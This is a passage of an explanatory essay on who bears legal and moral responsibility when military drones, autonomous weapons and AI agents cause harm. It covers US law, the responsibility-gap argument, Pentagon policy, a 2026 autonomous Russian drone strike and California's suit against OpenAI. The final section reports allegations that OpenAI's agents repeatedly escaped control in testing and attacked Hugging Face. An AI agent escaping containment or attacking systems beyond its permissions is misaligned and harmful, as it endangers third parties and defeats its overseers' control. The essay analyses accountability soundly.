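The Reaper crew of April 2019 helped cause the loss of control by following their checklist, so they had done nothing to be blamed or punished for. A commander could also reprimand a pilot who broke a rule without causing a mishap. For example, a pilot might leave the throttle lever at idle, as the pilot in the February 2024 mishap did, but notice in time. A manufacturer can be legally liable without being to blame, because American product liability law may require it to pay for a badly made part even if everyone at the factory was careful.

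The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows that the law can treat two contributors to the same death very differently. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver's inattention caused the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

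### What a court may hear

Under Section 2254(d) of Title 10 of the United States Code (official text on GovInfo), a court hearing a civil or criminal case about an aircraft accident may not consider the investigators' opinion on the cause or contributing factors as evidence. Nor may anyone treat that opinion as an admission of liability by the United States or by a person the investigators named.

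The rule keeps the board president's conclusion out of court, but not the evidence behind it. If a Reaper injures someone on the ground and the president names the engine's design as the cause, the injured person cannot show a jury that conclusion, but can use the flight data and call an engineer who independently reaches the same one. The same statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, directs the services to release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other factual information on request.

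There are good reasons for the rule. Nobody cross-examines a board president, who needs only a preponderance of the evidence to reach a conclusion, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A president who knew that one sentence in the report could cost the government or a contractor millions of dollars might also word it more vaguely.

The rule covers aircraft accidents, so as worded it does not protect an opinion about a drone boat or a ground robot. It also does not appear to stop a commander from relying on the accident board's opinion when issuing a reprimand, which is neither a civil nor a criminal proceeding. Some losses give commanders little reason to discipline anyone. According to Air Force Special Operations Command's *MQ-9A abbreviated AIB report released*, the board that investigated the loss of a Reaper in July 2016 found that the fuel control unit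 had failed and that no crew could have kept the aircraft flying.

### Suing the manufacturer or the government

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The case led the Supreme Court in 1988 to set out the government-contractor defence. A company is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

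1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The company warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against performance, and that this choice belongs to the government. If juries could hold contractors liable for that choice, the contractors would raise their prices to cover the cost.

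If the manufacturer had left the loose washer across the pins in the April 2019 mishap, the defence would not protect it from liability for that mistake. No approved drawing would have shown a washer there, so the second condition would fail. But the defence might still protect the manufacturer from liability for the console design that let loose metal short the pins, if the Air Force had approved that design in detail.

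The American defence does not apply to Watchkeeper, which is British, but the aircraft's landing software shows why working as designed would not be enough to satisfy it. The software conformed to its specification, which meets the second condition. The first is doubtful because the ministry's own panel later had to read the software's precise rules under the companies' supervision, so the ministry is unlikely to have approved them. The third is also doubtful, because Thales had limited its own flights in cloud since 2013 without telling the airworthiness authority, which suggests that the company knew of a danger that the ministry did not.

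Suing the government is often harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims over policy judgements, combatant activities in wartime and injuries in foreign countries. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing over injuries arising from their service. A soldier injured by a drone on an American base therefore cannot sue the government, and may be unable to sue the manufacturer if the fault was in an approved design. A civilian injured abroad may get a payment through the military's own claims process, but not for combat damage. A civilian injured in California would have a better chance of recovering damages.

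Courts have already applied these limits to a computerised weapon. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, using the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Families sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis, and a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. The claims failed because of immunity, although there was no doubt that people had decided to fire.

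### Discipline after drone mishaps

Little is publicly known about what happens to individuals after a drone mishap. Military law makes it an offence to neglect one's duty or to damage military property through neglect. Commanders can also use milder measures, such as a reprimand or the loss of a flying qualification. Air Force accident reports do not list these measures, and privacy law usually keeps them from the public, so the lack of published penalties is only weak evidence that nobody was punished.

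In the clearest public example, Admiral Harris took administrative action against the captain of the USS Chancellorsville and three others aboard for how they had defended the ship against a target drone. None of the four had launched or controlled the drone, and a separate failure had sent it towards the ship.

On 29 August 2021 a remotely piloted American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, because the people directing the strike believed that a car held explosives. The Air Force's inspector general found errors, including confirmation bias, but no violation of the law, and in December the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody. The strike was not a mishap in the military sense, since the missile hit what the crew aimed at. It is still a useful comparison for the argument that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible, because it shows how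 that can happen even when humans make every decision.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave that argument its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerned learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if that person could foresee it and had some control over it.
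2. A learning machine acts on rules that it acquired from data or experience, so its designers cannot foresee everything it will do.
3. Once the machine is running, its operators cannot foresee or control each act either.
4. The machine itself cannot bear blame.
5. So when the machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. If its designers warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the people who used it accepted that risk. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow argues that because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, using such weapons would be unethical.

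The first premise depends on how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Nobody is known to have predicted that cloud and a steep correction would make WK006 register a landing at 325 feet. But anyone who had read the safety advice from the first Watchkeeper crash knew that the software could register a landing in mid-air. Negligence law generally requires only that a person could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Read that way, the premise is plausible but excuses far fewer people. If it required foreseeing the exact sequence, it would also excuse almost everyone involved in an ordinary accident.

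Military mishaps offer little direct evidence about the second premise, because engineers wrote the rules that Watchkeeper and Patriot followed. This is the best objection to using past cases against Matthias and Sparrow, whose argument is about behaviour that nobody programmed. Still, the Watchkeeper crashes show that surprise alone doesn't remove responsibility. The hand-written rules surprised the people who owned and flew the aircraft, and Air Marshal Garwood still blamed the governance.

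The third premise fits the record well if it is limited to the last minutes before a mishap. Neither the crew of WK006 nor the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much reason to doubt what their systems showed them. But investigators who looked further back usually found a decision that somebody could have made differently. The team at Point Mugu launched a drone at a ship after its control system had failed that day, and the ministry resumed Watchkeeper flights without fixing the landing logic. The fourth premise is not in dispute here. Boards often name a broken part as the cause, but no one treats the part as something that can be punished.

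This evidence is weaker than it looks, because boards search for decisions that someone could change, and they will nearly always find one, since people build, buy and deploy every machine. Finding such a decision does not show that the person who made it deserves blame. Responsibility may also be divided among so many people that no individual's share matches the harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The stalled Watchkeeper repairs left a kind of responsibility gap, but it came from how people had organised the work rather than from anything a machine had learned.

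### Who could fill the gap

One proposal is to hold the commander responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, commanders are liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit drones neatly, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone has no criminal intent. The "should have known" standard is still useful for judging the commander's own decision to send the weapon. It works better after a first failure, because before that the commander may have had no warning.

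Designers also have duties. Engineers can check whether a rule they wrote is the right one, but they cannot inspect a learned rule in the same way. They therefore have more reason to test the system widely, limit where it can operate and tell users what is still unknown about it. A designer who does all this may still be surprised by what the system does, and may then deserve no blame. Sparrow's argument applies to such cases, but they are far fewer than all the cases in which a learning machine does harm.

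The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a person of sufficient rank could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. The Air Force already does something similar, on a modest scale, for aircraft losses. When a commander knowingly risks a drone in bad weather, the chief of safety receives the name of whoever accepted the risk. A signature shows whom to ask afterwards. But if the signer cannot learn how the weapon works or refuse to use it, the arrangement only decides in advance who will be the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

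Organisations can also take responsibility collectively. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting liability. The settlement compensated people who had lost in court, and nobody had to decide how much blame each sailor or programmer deserved. But taxpayers paid for it, so this approach may do little to change the decisions of future officers and officials.

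### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon deals with the problem mainly by requiring people to make and approve decisions before a weapon is used. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its policy, Directive 3000.09, to November 2012 and lists the latest update as January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

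Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each shot. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this standard with those of other allies. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions and design it to finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or request further instructions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) states that the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

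Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a new working group would gather information for those officials, who would still make the decision. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. A Patriot battery would probably qualify, so the type of system involved in the best-documented accidental deaths might not need this approval.

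The 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, according to an excerpt from the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon therefore knew that its weapons could fail in situations it hadn't predicted, so officials who approve a weapon under such a policy can't easily escape responsibility by arguing that such a failure was unforeseeable.

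The directive does not assign blame after a death, and it gives victims no right to sue. It is useful because investigators can use it to compare what people did with what they were supposed to do, and to find out who approved the weapon. Some of those comparisons are difficult because the directive's word "appropriate" is vague.

The policy is also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues that people routinely confuse the categories of weapon.

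Congress may put parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill, approved by a Senate committee on 10 June, that emphasises "ultimate human responsibility" while encouraging the Pentagon to use more autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving them, but does not explain what human judgement would consist of. The reporting requirement could matter more than the general language about responsibility, because outsiders cannot hold anyone to account for an incident they never hear about.

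### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killing civilians.

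The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the newspaper's report, relays the Ukrainian investigators' findings that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. The drones contained small commercial Nvidia computers. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored terrain images and the code showing which objects it had been trained to recognise. These findings come from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

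If the findings are right, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its final target there by itself. It had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. No human could have called off the attack at the end, so the third premise of the responsibility-gap argument holds for the last part of the flight. The rest of the argument does not fit this case. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city could foresee that it might kill people there, whichever tank it chose, and so could whoever trained it to look for propane tanks.

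The learned targeting may not have caused the deaths. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel. If a human had picked the tank and the drone had flown the same path without an operator, it would presumably have hit the same wall. Blame would be harder to assign if a drone sent to an isolated military fuel depot passed over it and attacked a petrol station several kilometres away because the tanks looked similar. Even then, an investigator would ask why nobody had confined its search to the depot.

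Holding anyone responsible for the Zaporizhzhia strike is difficult mostly because Ukraine cannot question the people who planned it. Ukraine has the computer but not the operator's orders, the training records or the name of the officer who approved the test. Russia could supply those but has little reason to. An operator's radio link would not have solved this problem.

### California's suit against OpenAI

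The July break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of the second premise, because OpenAI's agents did learn their behaviour. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably".

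Those claims are compatible, and together they answer much of the responsibility-gap argument. A company may be unable to predict which system its agents will attack and still know that agents with advanced hacking skills might attack something. Their unpredictability is a reason to contain and watch them more closely. Bonta alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards during testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference.

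No court has yet tested these allegations, and some are stronger than others. Bonta emphasises that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number shows a continuing problem, but it helps prove that the July attack was foreseeable only to the extent that the company knew, or should have known, about some of those incidents by then. The alleged warning signs are better evidence because they came before the attack.

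Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Neither requires the state to identify the engineer or manager most at fault. The state can seek a court order and civil penalties against the company as a whole, which avoids the problem of many hands but may not hold the individuals who made the decisions responsible.

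An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a poor defence to the charge of carelessness. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every major laboratory knew that agents escape, it is also harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have expected an escape.

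No equivalent of section 2254(d) protects OpenAI, and courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. Bonta's lawyers can therefore try to use OpenAI's published finding that its training may have encouraged the agents' behaviour. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.
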